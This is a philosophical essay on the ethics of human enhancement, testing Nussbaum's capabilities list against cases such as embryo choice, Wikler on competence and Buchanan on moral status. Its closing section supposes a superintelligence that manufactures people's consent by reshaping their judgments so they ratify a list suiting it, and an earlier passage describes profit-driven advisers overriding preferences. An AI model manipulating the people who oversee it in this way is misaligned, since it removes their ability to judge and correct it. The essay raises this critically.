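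In a follow-up post, Yudkowsky answers that a benevolent superintelligence may decline to offer some choices. He considers it a serious matter to stop people from using abilities they acquired themselves, but thinks nobody is obliged to give them dangerous powers. He suggests that the more dangerous a change is, the more of the work people should have to do themselves. For example, someone who wanted to rewire their brain's pleasure centres would first have to learn the neuroscience, and by then might be wise enough not to do it.

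Giving dangerous enhancements only to people who make the effort to seek them out would respect people's freedom more than a ban, and access to many dangerous things already works this way. But effort is a poor test of wisdom, since a severely depressed neuroscientist would pass it and a sensible bus driver might not. This approach also lets the superintelligence treat adults much as Nussbaum thinks governments should treat children, by keeping risky things out of their reach. A better compromise would be for the superintelligence to publish a list of the enhancements it doesn't offer unprompted, with its reasons. People could then ask for an enhancement on the list, and voters could object to the list.

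*Free to Optimize*, another post in Yudkowsky's series, describes help so powerful that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them. A superintelligence might arrange the divorced man's life so that he would be equally happy with or without the treatment. He could choose freely, but his choice would hardly matter, and practical reason is worth little to people whose plans make no difference to how their lives go.

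Nussbaum discusses a similar danger in assisted suicide, which she would allow with enough safeguards against manipulation and pressure. She worries especially about relatives who can't afford an old person's care. The equivalent safeguard for enhancement would be to keep anyone who profits from an enhancement from influencing the advice about it. Altman himself describes social media feeds as misaligned AI, because they keep people scrolling against their own long-term preferences. A company that sold brain upgrades through a much cleverer adviser would have the same incentive to override those preferences, and would be far better at it.

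Removing the profit motive wouldn't solve the problem of timing, because even a well-meaning adviser has to choose when to raise an enhancement. But people could set the terms in advance, for example by telling the system not to raise enhancements within a year of a divorce or a death. The system could also ask the same question in different words and in different months, and act only if the answer stayed the same. If the divorced man said yes in the week after the divorce, in spring and again the next autumn, the timing would not explain his answer. The system would still choose which facts to mention, so the man might also want a second opinion from one that somebody else had built.

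### Choosing for children

None of these safeguards help someone who hasn't been born. If a treatment has to begin in the embryo, the parents make the choice. Nussbaum allows adults to decide a great deal for children, but the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that genetic enhancement is different. A teenager can challenge the way her parents raised her and give up the piano, but she can't do the same with a gene they chose for her. Her parents' plans would be part of her body, and Habermas thinks this would make it harder for her to see herself as the author of her own life and as her parents' equal. He accepts genetic changes that prevent serious disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would agree.

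Nobody chooses their own genes, and a girl whose parents had left hers to chance couldn't change them either. Habermas's point is that her genes would then not reflect anyone's plans for her. That difference is real, but how much it matters depends on whether she can undo what her parents did. If she could reverse the change at 18 with the same technology, she would have a way to answer her parents, and much of the objection would disappear.

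Another worry is that many parents, each choosing freely, would make the same choice. The philosophers John Harris and Julian Savulescu argue that parents have a moral duty to have the children with the best prospects they can, but that the law should leave the decision to them. Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, argues that this duty leaves parents almost nothing to decide, because in any environment one of two embryos will nearly always have better prospects than the other. Where sexism gives girls worse prospects, the duty would require parents to choose boys. It would also require them to choose a stranger's spare embryo if it had better prospects than any of their own. In much of the West, Sparrow says, parents would end up with tall, white, probably blond boys.

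Savulescu replies that people should respond to prejudice by changing society rather than children. Sparrow answers that this gives up some of the child's welfare for a social goal, which advocates of the new eugenics say they don't do. Sparrow also doubts that Harris and Savulescu can keep the state out of parents' choices. If parents do wrong by having a child with poorer prospects, he argues, it is hard to see why a government shouldn't persuade them with campaigns and rewards, or even use mild coercion when enough is at stake.

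Sparrow's argument is about what follows from a duty to have the best child, so it doesn't show that parents who reject that duty would choose alike. Nussbaum's approach gives them a reason to reject it. Sparrow argues that a duty to have a child who is merely "good enough" needs a stopping point, and that normal human capacities are the only plausible one. But Nussbaum's thresholds could also be the stopping point. If a child would meet them, parents could prefer a musician or an athlete, or leave the child's talents to chance, without doing wrong.

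But Sparrow also predicts that competition, unlike the duty, would eventually leave parents no real choice, because children whose parents declined enhancement would stand no chance against the rest. This forecast is more plausible for abilities that employers reward, such as memory, than for a magnetic sense or a very long life.

A superintelligence could make it easier for parents to wait and let their children choose. Parents now have to decide before birth because embryo selection is possible only then. If a 20-year-old could improve her own memory, her parents could leave that decision to her. Parents would have to decide only about changes that, like learning a first language, work best early in life. Nussbaum's argument for schooling would support any of those changes that a child would need to reach the capability thresholds as an adult.

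Waiting would still put a child at a disadvantage if other parents didn't wait. A girl with an ordinary memory, in a class where everyone else remembered each lesson perfectly, would fall behind long before she was old enough to choose. Her parents would be in the same position as the athlete who would rather not take steroids. If early treatment carried health risks, Nussbaum's argument about steroids would support a common minimum age for it. If the treatment were safe, that argument wouldn't apply, and the case for a minimum age would have to rest on the child's interest in making the choice herself.

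## How one person's enhancement changes what others are owed

When other parents enhance their children, a child with an ordinary memory falls behind even though nothing about her has changed. The same can happen to adults, as in the case that opens Nussbaum's 2002 essay on genetics, which she takes from *From Chance to Choice*. Katherine and Bill apply for the same management job. Katherine's application includes a certificate from a firm called Opti-Gene, showing that she has bought genetic services to improve her memory and strengthen her immune system. Bill couldn't afford them. He objects that hiring people for their genetic improvements violates equal opportunity, because jobs should go to people on merit. Katherine replies that merit means hiring the best candidate, and that she is the best candidate.

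Nussbaum thinks the dispute is partly an old one. If Katherine had inherited her good memory from her parents, most Americans would say that she and Bill simply are who they are. Some egalitarians would disagree. They would probably still give Katherine the job, but they would change how society distributes rewards and opportunities so that Bill got extra help and Katherine's talents benefited everyone. Their answer also suits enhancement, because it separates the choice of a manager from what society owes the applicant who loses.

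Bill has no claim to this particular job, though Nussbaum's list gives him a claim to seek work on an equal basis with others. One rejection doesn't take that away, but if nearly every employer asked for a certificate, he would fall below the threshold without having become worse at anything. Katherine wouldn't have wronged him. His claim would be against the society that let certificates become a condition of work.

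In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) counts competitive disadvantage among five ways enhancement might harm other people, but doubts that all such harm is a reason for restraint. In his example, Jane can't afford the latest textbook, and her classmates can. If she catches up by taking a cognitive enhancer that they aren't using, she makes them less competitive, but their advantage was unfair. Bill can't afford the textbook either, and he isn't taking the enhancer.

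Katherine volunteers her certificate because it helps her. *Moral and social reasons to acknowledge the use of cognitive enhancers* argues that even people who favour cognitive enhancers should accept a duty to disclose their use in competitive selection. Disclosure would let an employer take Bill's worse start into account, but it would equally let an employer reject everyone who hadn't used enhancers.

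### How a threshold moves

An invented example shows how much depends on the way society sets the threshold for help. Suppose that scores for a mental ability follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The threshold is 70, and the 2.3 percent of people who score below it have a claim to help. Then a treatment adds 45 points to the scores of a representative 40 percent of the population.

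The average rises to 118, which is 100 plus 40 percent of 45. The standard deviation rises to about 26.7, because the population now has two groups whose averages are 45 points apart. The untreated 60 percent have the same abilities as before. Whether more of them now have a claim depends on the rule that produced the figure of 70.

| Rule for setting the threshold | Threshold after the treatment | Untreated people below it |
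|---|---|---|
| A fixed score | 70 | 2.3 percent |
| 70 percent of the average | 82.6 | about 12 percent |
| Two standard deviations below the average | about 64.7 | about 1 percent |
| The score that ordinary institutions require, once people have redesigned them for the enhanced | 100 (assumed) | 50 percent |

Using a fixed score means assuming that what a person needs doesn't depend on what other people can do. This is plausible for remembering to turn off the stove or recognising one's relatives, and a fixed score gives governments a target that doesn't change.

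Setting the threshold at 70 percent of the average assumes that the gap between people matters in itself. Many European countries similarly set the poverty line at 60 percent of median income. More than five times as many untreated people now fall below the threshold, whether or not they have trouble in their daily lives. The rule also needs a scale on which zero means none of the ability, so it can be applied to a count of remembered words but not to IQ scores.

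The two-standard-deviation rule assumes, as Boorse's account of health does, that falling short means being untypical. It has the strangest result. A woman who scores 67 had a claim to help before the treatment existed and loses it afterwards, although she now lives among people with much better memories than hers. The threshold drops below her score because the treatment widens the spread of scores by more than enough to cancel the rise in the average. If the treatment kept spreading, the threshold would pass 70 again once a little over half the population had received it, and would reach about 100 at 90 percent, leaving half of the remaining untreated people below it. The cut-off is not a natural boundary either. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* points out that when many factors influence an ability, a very low score need not come from any distinct disease.

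Under the last rule, what matters is whether a person can take part in society as it is organised. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, but the mechanism is realistic. Employers, courts and tax offices design their forms and procedures for the people they usually deal with, and if those people became much more capable, the procedures would probably become more complicated. Half of the untreated people, or 30 percent of everybody, would then be unable to cope without help, even if nobody intended this. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want*, a paper on threats from neurotechnology, observes that advanced societies already seem to require more and more cognitive ability.

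Nussbaum's theory fits the last rule best, because she asks for combined capabilities, which depend on a person's circumstances as well as their abilities. On this reading, people are entitled to the same thing as before, a real chance to vote, work and use the courts, but they now need a score of 100 to have it. A society can also lower the required score again by redesigning the institutions.

### Capabilities that depend on other people

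Political participation, work and self-respect depend heavily on how a person compares with others. Bill's vote still counts as much as Katherine's, but he would also have to follow the debate, persuade other citizens and perhaps run for office among people who think faster than he does. Employers rank applicants, so an applicant's chances fall when a rival improves. Self-respect depends partly on whether other people treat someone as worth listening to.

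Health and play depend on other people much less. Katherine's better immune system doesn't weaken Bill's body, and he may even catch fewer infections from her. He can enjoy cards as long as he can find opponents near his level, and 60 percent of the population is still available.

Most useful abilities are partly competitive. Peter Singer argues, in a chapter that Bostrom and Savulescu summarise in *Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008), that many enhancements would bring more than a competitive edge. Katherine's memory helps her beat Bill to the job, and it also helps her do the job well. If every applicant had the same memory, it would give none of them an edge, but the company would still be better run. Bill might also benefit as a customer. Douglas cites Buchanan's prediction that enhanced people would be more productive, which should lower prices, speed up science and help with threats such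 as pandemics.

The distinction can also disappear over time. If companies tested new medicines mainly on enhanced patients, or clinics explained treatments in terms only enhanced patients could understand, Bill's health would begin to depend on his relative position too. A government could reasonably use a fixed standard for health and play at first, but it would need to check whether ordinary people were still getting the same care.

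Self-respect is the hardest to protect, because practical changes such as simplifying a form cannot secure it. Dede (2021), in *Inequality and Discrimination in Biomedical Enhancement*, argues that existing inequality shapes the demand for enhancement, and that people see it as a way to win competitions in a culture prejudiced against disabled people. If so, giving Bill the treatment would move him up the ranking, but the ranking would remain for whoever was then at the bottom.

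### Wikler on competence

Daniel Wikler, who co-wrote *From Chance to Choice*, asks whether enhanced people could be justified in restricting everyone else's civil liberties. He starts with how societies now treat people with cognitive impairments. Egalitarians believe that all competent people should have the same civic status, even though their mental abilities differ. Adults whom the law considers incompetent may lose the right to vote, to make certain financial decisions or even to go where they like, and few people object. Wikler then imagines a large population as far above today's normal adults in intellect as those adults are above people now considered incompetent.

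In the invented example, the average treated person scores 145 and the average untreated person 100. That 45-point gap is as large as the one between an average person and someone who scores 55, well below the original threshold. If competence is relative, measured against the rest of the population, Bill could lose the liberties that people who score 55 may lose today. If competence is a threshold, meaning enough ability to manage one's own affairs, he keeps them however clever his neighbours become. Bostrom and Savulescu report that Wikler, after distinguishing these views, tentatively concludes that the enhanced could be justified in restricting ordinary people's liberties, and that under certain circumstances at least they might even have a duty to treat ordinary people paternalistically.

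Liberals have good reason to prefer the threshold view, because they let the state interfere with people who can't run their own lives, but not with people who run them less well than someone cleverer would. Under the relative view, professors could take charge of their students' savings. That view would also endanger enhanced people. A superintelligence's abilities would exceed Katherine's by far more than hers exceed Bill's, so the argument for letting her restrict his liberties would also justify letting the system restrict hers.

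But the threshold view protects Bill only while everyday affairs stay about as difficult to manage as they are now. If enhanced people wrote pension contracts so complicated that someone with a score of 90 regularly lost his savings, he would no longer be competent to manage a pension. The contracts would have caused his incompetence, and simplifying them or giving him an adviser would solve the problem without taking away any of his rights.

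The argument also covers two kinds of restriction that may need different justifications. Paternalism overrides a person's choices about their own life, while restricting the vote gives some people more power over everybody. The political philosopher David Estlund accepts that a "competence gap" can justify paternalism in special cases, such as children, when paternalism prevents serious enough mistakes. He then asks why a large enough gap couldn't also justify giving more political power to those who know better. One difference is that citizens vote on questions of value as well as fact. Katherine's better memory may help her predict the effects of a tax more accurately than Bill, but it doesn't entitle her to decide how much his interests matter.

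Nussbaum would reject Wikler's starting point. She would let even people with severe cognitive disabilities keep their vote, with a guardian casting it if necessary. By that standard, an enhanced majority could at most offer Bill help. Wasserman and McMahan's objection to surrogate votes would be much stronger in his case, because he has firm opinions about the candidates.

### Buchanan on moral status

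Enhanced people might also come to count for more morally than everyone else. Allen Buchanan, who co-wrote *From Chance to Choice*, examined this possibility in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). In his terms, a being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right, and one being has higher moral status than another if it counts for more.

Buchanan doubts that enhancement could raise anyone above the status of a person. On the account he has in mind, persons are beings who can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable. This capacity works as a threshold, so having more of it than the threshold requires doesn't raise someone's status. Existing people differ greatly in how well they reason, but better reasoners don't have more rights. Buchanan's moral equality assumption is that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral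 status. Much better reasoners would then be enhanced persons with no higher moral status. He adds that nobody has described what a higher threshold would be like, though he accepts that people might just lack the imagination.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that the equality of existing people supports only a weak threshold, under which moderate improvements don't change a person's moral status but very large ones might. Similarly, a language school can put students of quite different ability in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. Agar also thinks we should expect to be unable to describe the higher status, because if it consisted in a cognitive capacity, anyone who properly understood that capacity would already have it.

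Buchanan also questions how anyone could have more protection than a person, since it is already wrong to sacrifice a person for the greater good. Agar borrows an answer from McMahan, who thinks this protection comes in degrees. It might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to save a whole town, but it would be wrong to sacrifice a being with higher status even for that many people.

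To find out whether such a status exists, Agar would defer to the sincere judgment of beings cognitively far superior to us, as a moderately talented student accepts a mathematician's word that 0.999… equals 1. By this argument, if a superintelligence sincerely reported that Katherine counted for more than Bill, Bill would have a reason to believe it. The reason would be weak, because the student can learn the proof, while Bill by hypothesis could never understand the superintelligence's justification. Bill would also have to trust that the system's owners, who would probably be enhanced themselves, had not influenced its view.

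In *Genetic enhancement, post-persons and moral status*, the philosopher David DeGrazia argues that if people accept a threshold of moral status that places them above animals, they should accept that there could be another one above them. He would rather drop the idea of levels and let differences in beings' interests justify differences in how we treat them. *Persons, post-persons and thresholds* (2012) replies that DeGrazia gives no reason to disbelieve the moral equality assumption and only presupposes that it is false.

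Agar's ladder of statuses requires that cognitive capacity confer moral status. On Nussbaum's account, Katherine and Bill have the same dignity however much Katherine can remember, but Bill's safety would still depend on whether enhanced people accepted that.

Douglas (2013) thinks Buchanan's response fails and argues instead that even if enhancement left ordinary people less immune to permissible harm, it need not make the overall distribution of that immunity among beings worse. This might reassure someone comparing whole populations, but it offers little to Bill. Nussbaum assesses each person's entitlements separately, so greater protection for Katherine could not make up for his loss. Agar concludes more cautiously from his own argument that it would be wrong to risk creating beings whose needs would take precedence over ours, since nobody is obliged to create them.

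### Universal access

A superintelligence that made enhancement cheap could offer it to everyone, which would answer Bill's complaint that he couldn't afford it. Researchers have proposed something similar for present technology. *Emerging Therapeutic Enhancement Enabling Health Technologies and Their Discourses* reports a suggestion that governments should link new enhancements to measures that reduce inequality, such as offering them affordably through public health care, instead of banning them. In Chile's debate over "neurorights" (legal protections for the brain and mind), *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation* calls for equal access, partly to prevent a cognitive elite from exploiting everyone else.

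Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, argues that two classes could emerge even if everyone has access to genetic enhancement. He imagines a liberal democracy where enhancements are safe, beneficial and affordable, but many citizens distrust the government, drug companies and scientists. Some of them refuse enhancement because they believe genes define human dignity, or that natural things are safe and artificial ones aren't. Bognar compares them with people who refused mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Over time, they and their descendants find it harder to compete for good jobs and become an underclass.

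Bognar finds that liberal theories have trouble objecting when people who refuse enhancement end up disadvantaged. A liberal state can't force treatment on them. Compensating them seems to reward irrational behaviour, and restricting enhancement for everyone else would favour one group's values over another's. On one interpretation he considers, the state owes nothing to people who refuse, because their disadvantages result from their own choices.

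That conclusion is much weaker for the refusers' children, who didn't make the choice. It is also weaker on Nussbaum's approach, where people's claims to the central capabilities don't depend on how wisely they have chosen. If an adult who declined an enhancement also lost any real chance of earning a living, the offer would resemble the dime that Nussbaum says a government must not offer, so universal access is necessary but not sufficient.

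### Limits on relative advantage

A superintelligence could instead keep the gap between people small. Nussbaum reports that *From Chance to Choice* considers banning some enhancements, such as greater intelligence or musical talent for one's children, because privileged parents could use them to produce children better than everyone else's. According to Bostrom and Savulescu, Singer mentions the alternative of offering an enhancement only to the worst off.

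In the invented example, the original treatment added 45 points to 40 percent of people, an average of 18 points per person across the whole population. Raising everyone who scores below 100 to exactly 100 would take an average of only 6 points per person. If everyone accepted the treatment, nobody would then fall below the score that the redesigned institutions required.

Singer also points out that countries that ban enhancement might fall behind economically. A worldwide limit would avoid that, but everyone would lose the discoveries and lower prices that highly enhanced people might have produced. A limit is easiest to justify where the benefit is mainly competitive, as with steroids in sport, and hardest to justify for something like immunity to disease.

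The limit could also become a way to oppress the enhanced. Bognar notes that the unenhanced might gain power if politicians exploited their distrust. In the invented example, the unenhanced are 60 percent of the population, so they could outvote everyone else.

### Separate spheres

Some activities could have separate divisions for enhanced and unenhanced people. This works well for play, since sport already separates competitors by age, weight and sex. It works less well for jobs. If a company reserved some posts for unenhanced applicants, Bill would find work, but his colleagues might assume he couldn't have got it otherwise.

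Enhanced and unenhanced people could also live in separate societies, as Bognar mentions. Nussbaum's comparison of human and chimpanzee communities gives this some support, because the abilities a person needs depend on the people she lives among. In a town of unenhanced people, nobody would need a score of 100 to fill in a form. A superintelligence could make such towns more viable by supplying goods that their residents couldn't make themselves.

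But both populations would share an atmosphere, an economy and probably the superintelligence, so they would still need to make some political decisions together. Separation could also become permanent. *From Chance to Choice* considers a future in which ethnic or religious groups design their children to have the traits they value, until distinct human types emerge and people can no longer appeal to shared needs and abilities. Nussbaum agrees that this would threaten the foundations of morality, and says it isn't clear how to prevent it. Separate leagues carry little of this danger because players in different leagues still belong to the same families.

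### Institutions that everyone can use

Douglas describes a single set of institutions built for the most capable people, rather than separate institutions for different groups. Today's democracies exclude children by law, and some cognitively disabled adults can't understand them. Vastly enhanced people might similarly claim a right to more sophisticated arrangements in which ordinary people could play no effective part.

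The comparison with children leaves out that children grow up. It also assumes that the way disabled adults are treated now is acceptable, when accessible design could include many more of them. Nussbaum notes that wheelchair ramps and accessible buses make mobility problems far less disabling, and public decisions could also be made more accessible. A superintelligence could explain a bill to each citizen at a level they could follow, answer their questions and pass on their objections. If this help let someone with a score of 70 use procedures designed for a score of 100, the share of untreated people below the threshold would fall from 50 percent back to 2.3 percent without any change to their brains.

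Enhanced people would bear some of the burden, because they would have to wait for others to catch up or accept simpler rules than they could manage. This seems fair for laws that bind everyone. They could still use more complicated arrangements among themselves, such as in a research team or a chess club, where nobody else would be affected.

Help of this kind would leave ordinary citizens dependent on the system that provided it. Bill could vote on every law but understand each one only through a summary he couldn't check. He would be safer if legislators kept the laws simple and used the explanations for what they couldn't simplify. Before voting on a draft, they could test it on a random sample of unenhanced citizens with no assistance. If most of the sample couldn't work out what the law required of them, the legislators would send it back for rewriting.

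## Whether the list stays stable when human beings change

Simple laws and accessible offices can keep unenhanced people above the thresholds as long as everyone still agrees which capabilities matter. Nussbaum justifies her list by what people recognise in their own lives, so enhancement could also change which capabilities they agree on.

By her test, everyone has a claim to a capability if people judge that a life without it would fall short of human dignity, and society then has a reason to forbid treatments that destroy it. Suppose a treatment dulls grief, and most parents in some country give it to their children. The children grow up, read about widows who wept for months, and see no reason why anyone should be able to do that. If their judgment settles the matter, the treatment has taken grief off the list by changing the people who judge, and nobody can object any longer that it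 destroys a central capability.

Bill, the job applicant with an ordinary memory, had a different problem, because he and his enhanced rivals still agreed that everybody should be able to work and vote. People who had changed enough might no longer agree about that.

In 2002, Nussbaum wrote that theories of justice normally distribute things among people who stay who they are and share a set of needs and abilities. Once a society can alter people in more than superficial ways, she wrote, the idea of a constant human nature starts to break down, and the idea of human flourishing seems likely to break down too. Five years earlier, in *Capabilities and Human Rights*, she had still treated biology as "a relatively constant element in human experience".

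Nussbaum's method surveys what people value now and what they valued in the past, so it can't show what they will value later. Almost everyone today regards autonomous choice as fundamental to human life, but Goldin imagines a series of minor neural additions that ends with cyborgs absorbed into a collective. Along the way, the consensus about what human life and thought consist of may well change. He asks what would stop the agreed list from changing too, and writes, "I am afraid that I have no answer." Aristotle could assume that species last forever and that natural abilities normally develop, but Goldin thinks we know too much about mass extinctions and political failure to be so confident.

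The danger depends on whether a change affects people's judgment. A stronger immune system gives nobody a reason to stop valuing friendship. Changes to emotion, attachment or reasoning are much more likely to alter what people think a life needs. These are only some of the possible enhancements, but they would be enough to produce Goldin's series.

### How the list has already changed

In the 1997 article Nussbaum calls the list "open-ended and humble" and accepts that people can always contest and remake it, as she already had. The table compares three stages of the list, using Blackford's summary for the earliest.

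| Subject | About 1990 | 1997 | 2000 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life | "A complete human life, as far as is possible" | A life of "normal length" | Same as 1997 |
| The body | Health, shelter, movement and sexual satisfaction in one item | A separate item on bodily integrity, including security against assault and domestic violence | Same, with slightly fuller wording |
| Individuality | Two entries, on living one's own life "and nobody else's" and on doing so in one's own surroundings | Neither entry; a new item on political and material control over one's environment | Same as 1997 |
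| Discrimination | No mention | Race, sex, ethnicity, caste, religion and national origin | Adds sexual orientation |
| Work | No mention | A right to employment | A right to seek employment on an equal basis with others |

Nussbaum attributes the 1997 revisions to her visits to development projects in India. She had previously given bodily integrity and control over one's environment a smaller role, partly because Western feminists often criticised such ideals of self-sufficiency as "male" and "Western". Clark (2013), in *Creating Capabilities, Lists and Thresholds*, traces changes to the wording on reproduction to a 1994 international conference on population, and changes to the wording on discrimination to the Indian constitution. Clark found only very minor differences between the 2000 and 2011 versions of the list.

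Most of these changes were refinements, because people who held the earlier version could accept the reasons for them. Anyone who believed in 1990 that people should be able to move about freely had only to learn how domestic violence confines women to see why the list should mention such violence. Replacing "the five senses" with "the senses" was a similar refinement. According to Crocker (2008), in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities*, the more general wording means that lacking one sense no longer rules out a fully flourishing life.

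The list's purpose did change. Crocker reports that before 1999 Nussbaum tended to regard the items as each necessary, and together sufficient, for a good human life. She now presents them as a minimum of justice. In *La ética del desarrollo humano y las Frontiers of Justice*, Gasper (2007) describes the same change from criteria for a good human life to a "decent social minimum".

Nussbaum also shifted her justification from human nature towards dignity, yet the items stayed much the same. Crocker's criticism suggests that this may not show the list is robust. He thinks the idea of dignity does not help select particular items, and doubts that the dignity of someone with advanced dementia depends on whether she can play. If he is right, the items rest on Nussbaum's considered judgments, and the list will stay stable only if the people who consider it later make similar judgments.

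Nussbaum's early account stressed what she called "strong separateness", the fact that each person has a life and a point of view of their own. By 1995 she was writing about guarantees against interference with choices "especially personal and definitive of selfhood", and by 1997 she had dropped the two entries on living one's own life. This made the list more useful to a woman whose relatives control her movements. It matters for enhancement because it also removed the words that most directly rule out a hive mind, whose members might all have joined willingly but would not be living their own lives and nobody else's. The entry on practical reason still protects them, though less explicitly.

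The change from a "complete" life to one of "normal length" also matters. "Complete" suggests that a life has a shape and that the person should reach its end, while "normal" suggests an average. The older word fits better with the reading on which a claim to more years depends on what people need them for.

People with the same kinds of body and mind made all these revisions. The history shows that the list changes in response to new information and to people whom philosophers had ignored. It doesn't show what would happen to the list if the people revising it had changed.

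### Coeckelbergh on what capabilities mean

Goldin notes that his use of the capabilities approach was anticipated in 2011 by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who argues that technology shapes what a capability is as well as helping people reach it. Letters, phones and social networking sites let people keep up friendships at a distance, and they changed what people understand by a social life. Likewise, good health meant something different before modern medicine. Coeckelbergh was mainly criticizing the usual view of technology as a mere means, on which a phone or a wheelchair helps someone reach a capability that people could have described without mentioning the device.

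Coeckelbergh gives the example of wings. If people acquired them, flying might become part of freedom of movement, and society might come to think it had failed to respect the bodily integrity of anyone without them. He concludes that a list of capabilities looks static but isn't, because the meanings of its words change with technology. Since people have always changed human life, he thinks the useful question is how we want to change it.

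The wings example is less radical than it seems, because it changes what a person needs in order to move freely but not what moving freely means. If architects stopped building stairs because nearly everyone could fly, a wingless person couldn't get to the upper floors, and she would lack freedom of movement as people understand it today. The friendship example is harder to explain away. Still, to say that phones changed friendship rather than replaced it, we need an idea of friendship that covers it both before and after phones. A friend on the phone knows you, cares what happens to you and can let you down. If a company claimed that its artificial companions satisfied the capability for affiliation, people could ask whether the same is true of the companions.

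So an item's meaning can drift and still have some limits. But because it can drift, someone could strip an item of its content without changing its text.

### Freezing the list

The simplest protection against unwanted change is to fix the list as it stands. Gasper gives a good reason to fix at least some priorities, since without them people in power have too much freedom to interpret what everyone is owed. This applies even more strongly to a superintelligence.

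If Nussbaum's list had been frozen in 1990, it would not have mentioned domestic violence or the vote. Freezing it now would similarly fail people whose needs nobody yet understands. For example, someone with a memory implant might need protection against other people reading or editing her memories, and the closest protection on the present list is freedom from unwarranted search. If Coeckelbergh is right, freezing the list's wording would not freeze its meaning. A government could keep the words "good health" for a century while doctors, insurers and advertisers changed what people took them to mean.

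### Revising it by consensus

Nussbaum's answer is to keep revising the list, with each change open to people of different outlooks. She relies more than Sen does on philosophical argument, and less on public discussion, to choose the items. Claassen sides with her in *Making Capability Lists*. Who is right matters little for the stability problem, because neural enhancements could change philosophers as easily as voters.

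Nussbaum refuses to base justice on people's preferences because deprived people adjust theirs to what they can get. Claassen and Düwell report a related criticism from others, that people's judgments about which capabilities matter are open to the same distortion. Nussbaum can reply that reasons, not the number of people who agree, decide what belongs on the list, but somebody still has to find the reasons convincing. She writes that human nature "just is an inside perspective, not a thing at all". If so, changing people's perspective changes human nature, and there is no further fact to appeal to.

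In Goldin's series, everyone changes in the same direction, and the consensus survives, though its content changes. *From Chance to Choice* warns of a future in which ethnic or religious groups each design their own children, which would lead people to change in different directions.

An overlapping consensus contains only what every party accepts, so it could disappear well before people had nothing in common. Suppose ten communities each engineer a different one of the list's ten capabilities out of their descendants. One community no longer grieves, another doesn't play, and a third has no interest in animals or plants. If each accepts only the items its own members still use, any two communities will both accept eight of the ten. But no item will have the support of all ten communities, so the common list will be empty.

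Nussbaum could reply that an atheist can support religious liberty, so the community that doesn't grieve could still vote for bereavement leave. But this tolerance relies on understanding. The atheist can see what religion means to a believer because she has convictions of her own that she wouldn't want the state to suppress. People who have never felt attached to anyone might see other people's grief as a habit that is expensive to accommodate.

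A society could prevent much of this drift by limiting what groups may do to children. Nussbaum's case for compulsory schooling implies that a community should not be able to design a child who could live only among its own members. A girl who can see ultraviolet light could still make a life elsewhere, but she couldn't if her parents had made her unable to trust anyone who lacked their religious experiences. A rule that every child must be able to leave would allow a great deal of variety and still keep some needs in common.

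### Giving each kind its own list

If people did become very different, each kind could have its own list. Nussbaum (2004) already does something like this for other animals, extending justice to them by protecting capabilities specific to their species, and *Justice for Animals* (2023) develops the idea at book length. A dolphin's claims depend on how dolphins live. On this approach, people who had removed their capacity for grief would not fall short of anything, because they would have their own form of life.

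The comparison fails in an important respect because the parents, companies or superintelligence designing new kinds of people would also be choosing the standard for them. Dolphins existed before anyone wrote a standard for them, so we can use it to judge how people treat them. Suppose a company created workers who needed no friends, rest or privacy. Their list would have no entries for affiliation or play, so the company could work them for 18 hours a day without denying them anything on it. This would give designers a reason to create people with few needs.

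To avoid this, we could hold that designers owe the people they create every capability on the designers' own list. The company would then have to give its workers the capacity for friendship and time to use it. The workers might later choose a different list, but the company couldn't make that choice for them in advance.

Separate lists also conflict with Nussbaum's reason for giving people with severe disabilities the same list as everyone else, which is that fellow citizens deserve equal respect. People who shared a parliament and a police force would still need common rules about voting and assault, whatever their bodies were like. Separate lists are more plausible for matters such as food, or for communities that have little to do with one another.

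### Basing it on agency

Claassen and Düwell's proposal to base the list on agency instead of humanity might solve more of the problem. They adopt Gewirth's argument for rights to freedom and well-being, which is supposed to bind everyone who acts for purposes. If the argument works, altering people doesn't weaken it as long as they remain agents.

This approach also allows the list to change while the principle behind it stays the same. Claassen and Düwell point out that this would happen if the natural environment changed dramatically, because agents would need different things. The same would happen if people changed. A mind running on a computer would need electricity instead of food, so a secure power supply would belong on its list for the same reason that nutrition belongs on ours.

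Gewirth also ranks what agents need, which Nussbaum refuses to do. Without basic goods, such as life and health, a person could hardly act at all. Nonsubtractive goods preserve people's existing ability to achieve their purposes, and additive goods increase it. An enhancement is normally an additive good, so other people's duty to help someone get one is relatively weak. Once she has it, taking it away would deprive her of a nonsubtractive good, which is more serious. This seems right for a woman who has built her career on an enhanced memory that its supplier wants to switch off.

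The agency approach has trouble with the cases that worried Goldin. If people merged into a hive mind that acted as a single agent, it might respect the rights of every other agent and have no individual members left to wrong. The principle could forbid the merger beforehand, but nobody inside could invoke it afterwards. It also doesn't clearly condemn the company that designs people who want only to work, since those people act voluntarily and for purposes. But Gewirth's definition of freedom includes a long-range ability to control one's own behaviour, so the workers would at least have to be able to change their minds.

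Nussbaum agrees that it is self-contradictory to argue about the ends of human life while denying that argument matters, but she doesn't rely on this type of argument. One reason to share her caution is that the argument might keep practical reason on the list however people changed, but love and play would still depend on what people happened to value.

### Telling revision from manufactured consent

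None of these responses fully addresses a superintelligence that both applies the list and alters the people who ratify it. Such a system could always comply, because it could change people until they ratified a list that suited it. It might even do this without implants, by writing most of the stories a society reads and watches and so gradually shifting people's judgments about what a human life requires.

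Nussbaum's work on deprivation gives a reason to distrust approval in these conditions. Her 1997 article repeats an example from Sen about a health survey in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows, though Indian widows were notoriously unhealthy. The widows had learned to expect very little. People whose maker had adjusted their expectations directly would be even less reliable judges of their own condition.

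Unaltered people are not reliable judges either. Someone who thinks 80 years is long enough may have adapted to a limit, as the widows did. Letting only unaltered people decide would therefore preserve preferences formed by such adaptation along with their wisdom.

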